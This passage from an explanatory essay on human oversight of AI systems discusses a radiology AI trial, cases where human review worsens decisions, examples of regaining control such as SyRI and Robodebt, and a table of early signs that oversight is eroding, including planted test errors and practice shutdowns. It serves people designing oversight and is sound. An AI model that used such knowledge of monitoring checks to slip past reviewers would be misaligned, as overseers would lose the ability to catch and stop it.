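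This trial is much stronger evidence than the Polish study because the researchers assigned the women at random. It also avoided several of the conditions that make oversight fail. A radiologist still saw every scan, the AI helped direct attention to the difficult ones, and biopsies and later diagnoses showed which readings were right. The trial doesn't show whether the radiologists will read scans as well on their own after ten years of working with the AI.

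Sometimes a human check makes decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In the purchasing example, the reviewer sees 228 correct decisions a day as well as 12 wrong ones. If she mistakenly changes 5% of the correct ones, she introduces about 11 errors while fixing seven. In that case the company should retrain her or show her fewer decisions, though it would still need somebody who could stop the agent.

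People have also regained control after losing some of it. In February 2020 a Dutch court halted SyRI, a government system for predicting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to privacy, and the government didn't appeal. American stock exchanges automatically pause all trading when prices fall too far in a day, to give people time to think. They did so four times in March 2020. Australia eventually repaid its Robodebt victims, but it took lawsuits, journalists and campaigners to end the scheme. Someone who gets a false debt notice can also complain more easily than someone who doesn't know that an algorithm left them off a shortlist.

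### Measurements that would show erosion early

An organisation could watch for each of these problems before anything went badly wrong.

| Condition | Early measurement |
|---|---|
| Too many decisions | Share of decisions that a person actually opens |
| Too little time | Time taken to halt the system, compared with how fast it can do serious damage |
| Results nobody can check | How often an independent expert, given a full day, disagrees with the reviewer |
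| Habitual trust | Share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch |
| Lost skill | Staff performance with the system switched off |
| Costly dependence | Cost and length of a practice shutdown |
| Unclear responsibility | Whether staff all name the same person when asked who can stop the system |

Planted errors are probably the most useful of these measures. Airports already use them by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. If the manufacturer planted 20 wrong orders a month, a reviewer who spots 60% of errors would catch about 12. She would catch six or fewer by chance in less than 1% of months, so a result that low would give the manufacturer good reason to investigate. The manufacturer would need to intercept the planted orders she missed before they reached a supplier.

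How often reviewers overrule the system is the measure companies are most likely to have already, but it is hard to interpret by itself. If a reviewer overruled the system 30 times a day last year and three times a day now, the system may have improved, or she may have stopped reading its output. If she also catches fewer planted errors now, the second explanation is much more likely.

Practice shutdowns cost money, so a company that depends heavily on its agent will be tempted to skip them. The manufacturer could start by switching off the agent at one plant for one day and having staff place the orders themselves. If they couldn't manage that, the finance director would know that the company's contractual right to switch off the agent was less useful in practice than it had appeared.
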